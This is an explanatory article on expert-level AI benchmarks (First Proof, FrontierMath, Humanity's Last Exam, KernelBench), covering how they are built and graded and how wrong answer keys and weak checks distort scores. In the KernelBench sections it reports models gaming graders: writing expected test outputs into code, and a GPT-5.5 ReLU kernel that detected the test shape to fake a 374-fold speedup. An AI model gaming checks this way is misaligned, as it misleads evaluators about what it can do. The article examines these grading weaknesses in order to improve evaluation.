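# Expert-level evaluation sets for frontier AI models and who can grade them

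## What an expert-level evaluation consists of

An evaluation set is a collection of tasks, called items, with a way of scoring the answers. Researchers use it to measure what an AI model can do. In an expert-level set, the items are pieces of research or skilled professional work, so few people could produce a good answer, and sometimes few could recognize one.

One example comes from topology, the study of shapes that may stretch and bend. The mathematician Sucharit Sarkar defined a family of spaces assembled from cubes of various dimensions and asked whether they are contractible, meaning that one can shrink such a space continuously to a single point without leaving it. A solid ball is contractible, but a hollow sphere is not. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) put this question and nine other unpublished research problems to four AI systems. The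 item calls for a proof because a coin toss would have an even chance of producing a bare "no".

Another kind of item requires the model to write a program. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a model code written in PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and asks for a replacement that computes the same thing faster. PyTorch does its heavy arithmetic on GPUs, chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once, by running small programs called kernels. If the code is a convolution followed by two simpler operations, for instance, one way to speed it up is to fuse all three into a single kernel, so that intermediate results don't have to travel to memory and back.

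A topologist has to grade the proof, but a computer can grade the kernel by running it alongside the original, comparing their outputs and timing both.

### From a problem to a score

Each item comes from a domain expert, someone who does research or professional work in its specialty. The research mathematicians who run the First Proof project asked each contributor for a problem with a complete proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. A second expert then refereed each proof, and some contributors revised theirs as a result.

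The candidate problems were then tested on the models available at the time, with 30 minutes per attempt. Two were dropped, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and the other because a model's search found a reference that quickly led to the answer. The models solved none of the remaining ten. Keeping only items that current models answer wrongly is a difficulty filter. Any model used in the filter starts near zero on the finished set, however good it is, so comparing it with a model that was not used is unfair to it.

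The model then responds under conditions the evaluators choose. First Proof gave each system 24 hours for all ten problems and allowed no human help. These conditions can affect the score more than the model does. In the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert cites a puzzle environment on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% inside a hand-built harness, the code around a model that manages its prompts and tools.

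A grader compares each response with a standard and assigns a grade, and the last step combines the grades into one number. For KernelBench, that number is the share of tasks on which the new kernel is correct and faster than the original by a chosen margin. First Proof's referees used four grades, of which the top two ("essentially flawless" and "requires minor revisions") count as a pass. Because First Proof has ten problems, each pass adds ten percentage points to a score. A score for one system should also be distinguished from a combined result for several. On seven of the ten problems, at least one of four systems passed, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this combines the four systems' results and is not a 70% score for any of them.

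Even with perfect grading, a model's score varies between runs because its responses differ somewhat each time. Lambert reports a standard deviation across repeated runs of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.22 points on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge. As a rule of thumb, he treats a gap of about one point between two companies' announced scores as noise.

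### What the grader compares a response with

The grader may be a person, a program or another language model (a model grader, often called an LLM judge). The same kind of grader can apply different standards. A model grader, for example, can use a stored answer or a list of criteria, or it can read a proof the way a mathematician would. Most expert-level sets use one of five standards.

An answer key is a stored answer against which the model's answer is checked. In FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, a correct answer scores one point and a wrong or missing one scores zero. The comparison requires no specialist knowledge beyond what went into the key. However, this method doesn't grade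 the reasoning, and it works only for questions with short answers.

An evaluation can grade code by running it and checking what it does. Ouyang and colleagues' grading program runs the original PyTorch code and the replacement on five random inputs and checks that the outputs match. It uses no stored reference kernels. The expert's work here is choosing tests that a faulty program would fail.

A referee is a domain expert who reads the whole solution and judges it, as they would for a journal. Research mathematics often needs one because a correct proof can look nothing like the contributor's own. On three of the First Proof problems, AI systems produced arguments that differed from the human solution, and a grader who could only look for similarities would have had trouble judging them.

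In a machine-checked proof, the model writes its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses this standard for 68 open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so its work can be graded even though nobody knows the answers.

A rubric is a list of criteria, each with points attached, that a specialist writes in advance. It suits work that can take many acceptable forms, such as a treatment plan or a legal memo. A medical rubric might award points for noticing that two drugs interact and deduct points for recommending a dose without asking about kidney function. The grader checks the response against each criterion and adds up the points.

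An expert who serves as a referee must judge each new response. With the other standards, most of the expert's work goes into writing the key, the tests, the formal statement or the rubric beforehand. Grading then takes little effort, but a mistake in the standard affects the grading of every model that follows.

### Wrong grades

A false accept is a wrong response that the grader marks as correct. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), model graders accepted a system's proofs of two problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the official graders then gave each proof one point out of seven. Grading by running code can also produce false accepts, since a kernel can match the original's output on five inputs and fail on a sixth. According to *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), several groups have independently found weaknesses in KernelBench's correctness tests.

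A false reject is a correct response that the grader marks as wrong. Often the cause is trivial, as with the grading programs Lambert describes, which search for a fixed phrase such as "The answer is:" and miss right answers that are worded differently. Sometimes the grading program itself is faulty. A January 2026 entry in the changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page records a fault that had affected earlier scores on one problem. Epoch re-graded the stored solutions and credited GPT-5.2 Pro, among other models, with a right answer.

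A trustworthy grade is both reliable and valid. It is reliable if the same response would get the same grade on another day or from another grader, and valid if it is right. Grading against an answer key is about as reliable as grading gets, but the grades can still be wrong if the key is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions, asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, so a model that answers "radon" is marked wrong every time. Lambert objects that chemists expect oganesson to be solid and reactive, and know it only as a handful of synthetic atoms.

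Lean's verdicts do not vary either, but they apply only to the formal statement it checks. A person has to judge whether that statement captures the original question. Reporting on ten results from OpenAI's Astra model in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem.

Referees, by contrast, can catch a badly posed question or a subtle gap, but they disagree with each other. For one submission on the contractibility problem, two referees recommended minor revisions and one recommended major revisions, according to the table of referee reports in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The editors chose minor revisions, which counts as a pass. If the referee who recommended major revisions had been the only one, the system would have failed the item.

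### How wrong grades change a score

The effect on the final number follows from a short formula. Let *p* be the true success rate, the share of items that the model really answers correctly. Let *r* be the false-reject rate, the share of correct responses that the grader rejects, and *a* the false-accept rate, the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts. Then

observed score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

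The first term is the share of responses that are correct and accepted by the grader, and the second is the share that are wrong but accepted. If *p* = 0.60, *r* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.05 on a set of 100 items, the model gets 60 right and the grader rejects 6 of them, leaving 54. The model gets the other 40 wrong, and the grader accepts 2 of them. The observed score is (54 + 2)/100 = 0.56.

Anyone who knows both error rates can run the calculation backwards:

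*p* = (observed score − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*)

In this example, the true rate is (0.56 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.60. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires *r* + *a* to be less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the observed score is the same whatever the model does, so the true rate can't be recovered from it.

But evaluators seldom know *r* and *a*. Suppose an evaluator sees 0.56 and knows only that each error rate is between 0 and 0.20. The true rate could be as low as 0.45 (with no false rejects and a false-accept rate of 0.20) or as high as 0.70 (with a false-reject rate of 0.20 and no false accepts). To narrow the range, the evaluator has to have a sample of responses re-graded by a more trustworthy grader. For expert-level items, that usually means paying the domain experts whom the cheaper grader was supposed to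 replace.

If the error rates are the same for all models, the ranking stays the same and the gaps between scores are multiplied by 1 − *r* − *a*. But the rates are likely to differ. Lambert mentions models that write the expected test outputs directly into their code, and a model that does this will have a higher false-accept rate than one that doesn't. Such differences can reverse a ranking. If a model is slightly weaker than the one above, with *p* = 0.55, but the grader accepts 20% of its wrong answers, its observed score is 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.585, which is higher than the better model's 0.56.

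False accepts inflate scores most on the hardest sets, where nearly all responses are wrong, so a grader that is adequate for an easy test can be useless for a hard one. If *r* is still 0.10, *a* is still 0.05, and the true success rate is 2%, then out of 1,000 responses, 20 are correct and 18 of them pass, while 980 are wrong and 49 of them pass. The observed score is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and almost three quarters of the accepted responses are wrong.

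### Why grading became a problem

For years none of this mattered much. One MMLU question asks for GDP per capita in the United States in 1850, in 2011 prices, and offers four figures from about $300 to about $15,000. Anyone with a table of historical statistics can check the answer. GPQA was harder to build, because several experts had to review each question, and it lasted correspondingly longer. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, dates its creation to the end of 2023 and its saturation to the winter of 2025. A benchmark is saturated when top models score too close to the ceiling for the test to separate them.

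OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA's questions, and 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems can take a specialist days. Scores this high reflect the grading as much as the model. With a false-reject rate of *r*, a perfect model would score 1 − *r*, so a rate of 4% would by itself explain all the points Astra lost on GPQA Diamond. A rate that high is plausible, given that Epoch's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of that benchmark's problems.

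Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the classic benchmark design as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours. It calls this design obsolete and suggests giving up at least one of these features. Test builders who want to keep easy grading can use problems that no human has solved. Models still have much room to improve on these. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, about two problems out of 68, with a budget of $300 per problem. But this approach works only where a computer can check the answer.

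Other evaluations accept outputs that are hard to grade and find people who can grade them. First Proof recruited 30 referees to judge 39 submissions. One submission, on random processes that evolve in space and time, claimed a complete proof, but its key step relied on a published theorem that holds only almost everywhere, and the proof needed it to hold everywhere. All three of its referees recommended rejection, and the editors remarked that a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the error.

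## Questions with fixed answers, and how often the answers are wrong

Having referees read every response, as First Proof did, would cost far too much on a set with thousands of items. Most large expert-level sets therefore ask questions with one short answer, which a program or a model grader checks against the answer key. Two of the best known are Humanity's Last Exam, which covers most academic subjects, and FrontierMath, which covers mathematics. Specialists wrote both and other specialists reviewed them, but auditors later found errors in a large share of each set's items.

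### Building Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they assembled the exam's 2,500 public questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and the rest ranges from chemistry to classics. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the others require an exact short answer.

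A contributor submitted a question, its answer and an explanation of the answer. Questions had to be precise and hard to look up, and could not be open-ended or open to interpretation. Contributors could draw on their own unpublished research.

The submission platform then put each question to several models. For a text-only question, these were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of OpenAI's o1. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

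Reviewers with graduate degrees chose submissions in their own fields, scored them against a rubric and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three such reviews. Organizers and expert reviewers then picked the final questions from about 6,000 candidates. Scale AI, the data company that co-organized the exam, reported that the first public release had 3,000 questions, more than the exam has now.

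The reviewers judged whether a question was clear, difficult and suitable for the exam. They did not have to confirm that the answer was right, and their instructions let them skip a full check of the explanation if it would take more than five minutes. For many questions, only the contributor had worked through the answer.

That contributor had good reasons to want the question accepted. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. A subtle mistake in the contributor's answer would help the question pass the screening, because models that answered correctly would be marked wrong, and a reviewer with five minutes was unlikely to notice the mistake.

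OpenAI's o3-mini model grades the exam. Its instructions are to extract the final answer from each response and check whether it matches the key, allowing for equivalent forms such as a fraction and a decimal. It must not try to solve the problem or argue for another answer, so it does not check whether the key itself is correct.

The first scores were very low, partly because of the filter. Someone who guessed on every multiple-choice question and left the rest blank could expect to score up to 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8%. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%. All three fell below the guessing score because the organizers had removed the questions these models could answer. GPT-5, which was released later and was not used in the filter, scored 25.3%.

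### Building FrontierMath

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced a set of several hundred unpublished problems that Epoch AI had developed with more than 60 mathematicians. One sample problem is to find a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular geometric structure. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and those in Tier 4 are research-level.

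Every answer has to be something a program can compare, such as a whole number, a matrix or an expression in SymPy, a software library for algebra. The program can recognize equivalent expressions, so (*x* + 1)² is still marked correct if the answer key has *x*² + 2*x* + 1. On each problem, the model can run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. Epoch AI makes it submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

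FrontierMath's answers are much harder to guess than those on a multiple-choice exam. They are large numbers or complicated objects, and reviewers check that someone who hasn't done the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly.

A second mathematician reviewed each problem. According to systems-analysis.ru, an online reference site, the review was blind and covered the correctness of the answer, its uniqueness and the program that checks it, and authors revised their problems in response. This review was more demanding than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. But few people can check these problems quickly. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, said the ones he saw were "all not really in my area" and that he had no idea how to solve them.

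OpenAI, one of the companies whose models are tested on FrontierMath, paid for the set. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI can see all 290 of the non-public problems in Tiers 1 to 3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch withholds the rest so that it can compare results with and without access. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those whose solutions are withheld. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI can see and 55% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison is not evidence that access helped, but with so few withheld problems, a modest advantage could easily go undetected.

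### What short answers leave out

Questions with fixed answers don't test the argument behind the answer, which is their most obvious omission. A mathematician can often become confident of a number long before proving it, by computing small cases and spotting a pattern, and a model that does the same gets full credit. This matters more in mathematics, where the proof is usually the result, than in engineering, where a number may be all anyone needs.

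The format also affects which problems people write. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by someone who has helped select problems for mathematics competitions, says there is no reason in principle why a problem with a numerical answer couldn't require as much creativity as a proof. But the writer, and others who had tried, found problems that do surprisingly hard to make. Problems with numerical answers tend to have a familiar main idea followed by a difficult calculation, which suits a model that has seen many similar problems and can run code.

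Sometimes a model avoids even the calculation. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Finding it is a useful research skill, but the author meant to test a different one, and a model gets the same score whichever it uses.

Some kinds of expert work, such as a historian's interpretation, don't fit the fixed-answer format because they have no single correct wording. "Humanity's Last Exam" acknowledges this limit and states that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model can do research autonomously.

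### One hundred questions from Leipzig

In the spring of 2026, 49 mathematicians tried to write research-level questions within these constraints. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes et al., 2026) presents the resulting 100 questions. The contributors wrote or finished most of them during a three-day workshop at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. The guidelines excluded proofs. A person would have had to understand a proof to grade it, and few of the researchers involved wanted to spend their time that way.

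Each question needed a unique answer that a reader could not realistically guess, even in several tries. This was sometimes hard because several questions turned out to have only a handful of possible answers. The guidelines also excluded questions whose solutions depend on unpublished work. This let other people check the answers, but many contributors regretted it because they would have preferred to write about their current research.

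The difficulty filter was milder than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. Five models attempted each question, and it could go forward if at most three got it right. The contributor then had to write out a full solution. This was only meant to make contributors think through their own answers, and the solutions weren't used for grading. In several cases, the contributor found a mistake this way and corrected the key. Contributors were unpaid.

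Some mistakes still remained after the workshop. A review by language models flagged 16 possible mathematical issues. The authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organizers dropped three. During later test runs, the authors corrected four more answers, in three cases to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

In May, the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 44 of the 100 questions in a single attempt, and 41 were not solved by any model. In September, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved 91, and only one question had never been solved by any model. Better models were only part of the reason, because the September runs allowed web search and code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions when it could run code, and 68 without code and at a slightly lower effort setting. The questions had also been public since June, and some of the papers they were based on may have been in the models'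 training data. Stump and colleagues conclude that we can no longer learn much about the best models from exercises based on published research.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The first major outside audit came in July 2025 from FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own agent, Crow, and independent experts to check the official answers and explanations for the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. About half of the answers had support, about a fifth depended on interpretation, and 29 ± 3.7% conflicted with peer-reviewed papers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions in response.

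One disputed question is how long a single-dose ampule stays usable after being opened in a sterile environment, and the answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse read the US pharmacy standard as allowing one hour only for vials and requiring ampules to be used immediately, and an outside expert agreed. Another question is what adult snakeflies have been seen eating, and the answer key gives nectar. FutureHouse found no source for this, and a study of the stomach contents of related insects had found aphids and some pollen. The evidence against the nectar answer is weaker than in the ampule case, because a hard-to-find paper may report a snakefly drinking nectar.

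The exam's organizers reviewed a biology, chemistry and health subset themselves and estimated a disagreement rate of about 18%. They used several reviewers per question and let the question's author respond. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when they counted every question on which at least one reviewer disagreed. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to count disagreement. The organizers point out that a single reviewer may not know about an old paper that settles the question, and that some questions rest on laboratory experience that was never published. That may be a fair defense of an answer, but it also means that an outsider cannot confirm it.

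For the exam as a whole, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. They used the results to remove or repair similar questions and then audited another 200. The second audit found a final disagreement rate of 15.4%, plus or minus about five percentage points given the sample size. The true error rate could be higher, because a student who makes the same mistake as a question's author will not flag it.

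The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (2026), covers all 2,500 questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues, who ran it, work at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, while several AI models made eight attempts at each question to show where they disagreed with the answer key. In-house experts made the final decisions and passed 668 questions unchanged. For flawed questions that looked repairable, two separate teams proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions.

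The remaining 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam, stayed uncertain. Zhai and colleagues lacked the evidence or expertise to settle them, and tagged each with the kind of specialist who might be able to. Many come from engineering, the humanities and other fields where the team did not attempt repairs.

Most of the faulty answers were simply wrong, with the share ranging from around 70% of answer errors in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. In computer science, most of the faults in question texts were garbled notation. But some corrections are debatable. One item concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by letting a smaller model draft text that the larger one accepts or rejects. The question was how often the draft would be accepted if both models were the same. The original answer was "less than 1", because rounding on a GPU makes the two runs differ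 slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value, though an engineer who has measured the rate might still prefer the original.

Many revisions changed only a question's explanation, which doesn't affect how the question is scored. The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions before and after the revision, first for all of them and then for those whose question text or answer changed.

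| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
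| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The ranking on the whole exam stayed almost the same, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max were no longer tied. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how many questions had faults that could affect a score. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 on the whole exam, which suggests that about 26% of the questions were changed. Most of the other models' gains imply almost the same share. That is well above the organizers' 15.4%, although some changes only fixed the wording of questions whose answer keys were right.

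Wrong answer keys also made models look more overconfident than they were. Models taking the exam state how confident they are, and the exam's organizers found that they were often very confident in wrong answers. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the revision. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that the old key had marked wrong.

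However, the gains are probably somewhat too large. Auditors who look for errors where models disagree with the key will mostly find errors that lowered models' scores. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, this method misses the error, and the model's answer still counts as correct.

### The correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath's first error estimate was much lower, at about 1 in 20 problems. Besiroglu and colleagues based it on second reviews of a random subsample and compared it with the error rates of other major datasets. According to Systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers, six cases of missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess.

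Two wrong answers out of 35 is 5.7%, close to the published estimate, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 19%. The published estimate also looks low because it seems to leave out problems with missing assumptions. A missing assumption can make a different answer correct, so it can harm a score as much as a wrong answer key. Including those cases raises the count to 8 problems out of 35, or 23%.

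On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After human reviewers went through the set, Epoch AI released version 2 on June 12. It had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. The share corrected or removed was similar in Tiers 1 to 3 (128 out of 300) and Tier 4 (19 out of 50), but Epoch removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and less than 2% of the others, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair. Epoch's release note doesn't sort the errors by type, so the review of 35 problems remains the best guide to the kinds of errors in the set.

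*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that scores rose sharply and the order of the models stayed much the same. It puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the difference to the corrections.

The corrections probably don't explain all of the increase in GPT-5.5's score. Its 35% on the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4 means it solved 17. If it kept all 17 and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved 29 of the 41 private problems in the new version, or 71%. Its reported score is slightly higher than this best case, so different settings or ordinary variation between runs probably contributed.

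Scores on version 2 soon approached the maximum. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch's June results, in which Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, while GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also ranked Fable 5 first. By the autumn, Epoch AI's *AI in math* page listed GPT-6 Astra as the leader on mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

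### How a difficulty filter collects bad items

A model is marked wrong when a question is too hard for it, but also when its answer is right and the answer key is wrong. A difficulty filter keeps questions that models are marked wrong on, so it keeps nearly every question with a bad key while removing most of the sound questions.

Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions and 5% have wrong keys. The models fail virtually all of those 50, so all 50 pass the filter. If the models fail 20% of the 950 sound questions, another 190 pass. The finished set has 240 questions, and 50 of them, or 21%, are bad. In general, if *b* is the share of submissions with wrong keys and *f* is the share of sound questions that the models fail, then

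share of bad items after filtering = *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Better models make *f* smaller and the problem worse. With 5% wrong keys among the submissions, the results are:

| Sound questions that the models fail | Wrong keys in the finished set |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 51% |

If contributors make mistakes in one question out of 20, and the filtering models can answer 95% of the sound questions, more than half of the questions left after filtering are flawed.

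For Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts (19%) produced questions that the models failed. If later review neither removed nor added errors, wrong answer keys in 3% of submissions would have been enough to produce the organizers' 15.4% error rate. The 3% figure is rough because contributors could change a question and try again, and many attempts were probably versions of the same questions. Repeated attempts also make errors more likely, since each new version is another chance to introduce a mistake that defeats the models.

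The Leipzig filter is less prone to this because it accepts questions that some of the models answer correctly. If an answer is hard to guess and a model reaches it independently, the key is very likely right. In the first round, at least one model matched the key on 59 of the 100 questions, so only 41 lacked this confirmation. Humanity's Last Exam accepted an exact-answer question only if no model agreed with its key.

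But filtering can't be the whole explanation, because 42% of FrontierMath's problems had errors and its announcement describes no such filter. Long, specialized problems are also easy to get wrong and hard to review. Whatever the cause, the questions that most need rechecking are those that no model gets "right", especially if several models independently give the same alternative answer.

### The most a perfect solver could score

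If a share *w* of the answer keys is wrong, a perfect solver scores 1 − *w*. In the filtering example, *w* is 21%, so the perfect solver scores 79%. The organizers' figure for the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam implies a maximum score of about 85%, while FutureHouse's figure implies 71% on the chemistry and biology questions. On the old Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the maximum would have been 62% if the right answer was marked wrong on all 19 flawed problems.

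When scores are well below the maximum, wrong answer keys have a limited effect on comparisons between models, as long as they affect all models about equally. This is consistent with the rankings staying stable after both corrections. When scores are closer to the maximum, wrong keys make them very hard to interpret. A model that scored 75% on the exam's chemistry and biology questions might be making many mistakes, or it might be close to perfect on the questions that have correct keys.

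A high score on a set with unguessable answers is evidence that the answer key is right. If a model independently reaches 40 of the 41 listed answers, at most one of them is likely to be wrong. This evidence is slightly weaker for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, because OpenAI has had the solutions to more than half of the problems.

A model can also score above 1 − *w* by giving the same wrong answers as the key. Such matches can happen by luck or through a common misconception on multiple-choice questions, but if the answers are unguessable, they would suggest that the model had seen the key. Humanity's Last Exam has published its questions and answers, so its organizers keep a separate private set to test whether models have seen them.

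## PyTorch and software tasks graded by running code

Two correct programs for the same task can differ in almost every line, so evaluators grade code by running it instead of comparing it with an answer key. Audits have found that these checks accept many faulty programs and reject many correct ones.

### How KernelBench grades a kernel

KernelBench has 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 tasks that each chain several operations together, and Level 3 has 50 whole neural networks. Each task fixes the shape of its inputs, for example 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns. The grading program runs the kernel on five random inputs, all of that shape, and compares its outputs with PyTorch's.

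Even correct outputs rarely match to the last digit. Computers round the result of each step, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different totals. The grading program therefore allows a tolerance. If *y* is a number in PyTorch's output and *x* is the number in the same place in the kernel's output, every such pair has to satisfy

|*x* − *y*| ≤ *atol* + *rtol* × |*y*|

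where *atol* is an absolute tolerance and *rtol* a relative one. KernelBench now sets both to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers. If PyTorch's answer is 2, the kernel's answer can be off by up to 0.0003.

The grading program also times both versions over repeated runs. The speedup is PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's time. Ouyang and colleagues combine correctness and speed in a measure called fastₚ:

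fastₚ = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above *p*) / (number of tasks)

Suppose a model attempts five tasks:

| Task | Correct? | PyTorch | Kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 6 ms | 2 ms | 3.0 |
| B | yes | 5 ms | 4 ms | 1.25 |
| C | yes | 3 ms | 3 ms | 1.0 |
| D | yes | 5 ms | 10 ms | 0.5 |
| E | no | 8 ms | 1 ms | 8.0 |

Four of the five kernels are correct, so fast₀ is 80%. Only A and B are faster than PyTorch, so fast₁ is 40%. Only A is more than twice as fast, so fast₂ is 20%.

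Kernel E is the fastest because it skips part of the computation, which also makes it wrong. If the grading program accepted it by mistake, fast₀ would rise from 80% to 100% and fast₂ would double, so false accepts inflate the scores for large speedups the most.

In February 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks. *KernelBench-Verified* tested newer models in May 2026, with stricter grading and five attempts per task, and reported 53% for GPT-5.5.

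### How a wrong kernel passes

KernelBench tests each task on only one input shape, so it can miss kernels that fail on other shapes. A GPU processes a long row of numbers in blocks, and if the row doesn't fill the last block, the kernel has to stop the empty places from affecting the result. Softmax, an operation that turns a row of numbers into proportions, raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total. The kernel should treat empty places as minus infinity, which adds nothing to the total. If it fills them with 0 instead, each one adds 1 to the total. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026), a softmax kernel with this mistake failed on rows of 3 numbers but passed on rows of 256, which left no empty places. An experienced kernel programmer would know to try a length that doesn't fill the last block.

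The input values can also vary too little. ReLU, a neural network operation, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. KernelBench's random inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The grading program recorded a 374-fold speedup. The kernel computed ReLU properly for any other shape, so varying the shapes would not have exposed the shortcut. Exposing it requires either testing negative inputs in the original shape or having someone who knows what ReLU does read the code.

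A tolerance can also be too loose for the task. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, examined KernelBench's softmax task, which has rows of 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1. No output can exceed *e*/393,216, or about 0.000007, because the numerator is at most *e* and the denominator is at least 393,216. Zero is therefore always within the tolerance of 0.0001, and a kernel that writes only zeros passes. Noticing this takes only school algebra, but someone has to think to check how large the correct outputs are.

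KernelBench also accepted a softmax kernel that skipped half the output positions, and another that lacked a barrier, an instruction that makes parallel threads wait for each other. Without the barrier, a thread may read a number before another thread has written it. Nvidia's tool for finding such faults flagged this kernel, but it also flagged Nvidia's own fast matrix-multiplication kernels, probably wrongly. Someone who understands parallel programming therefore still has to interpret its warnings.

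The timing can also be wrong. A GPU can work through several queues of instructions, called streams, at the same time. If a kernel does its work on one stream while the grading program times another, it appears to finish almost at once. *KernelBench v0.1*, an account of the set's flaws by Scaling Intelligence Lab, the Stanford group that built the set, suggests comparing each result with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 GPU can do at most 990 trillion per second in the relevant number format, so a kernel timed at under 0.138 milliseconds can't have done the work. Anyone with the chip's specification sheet can make this check, but it catches only the most extreme cases.

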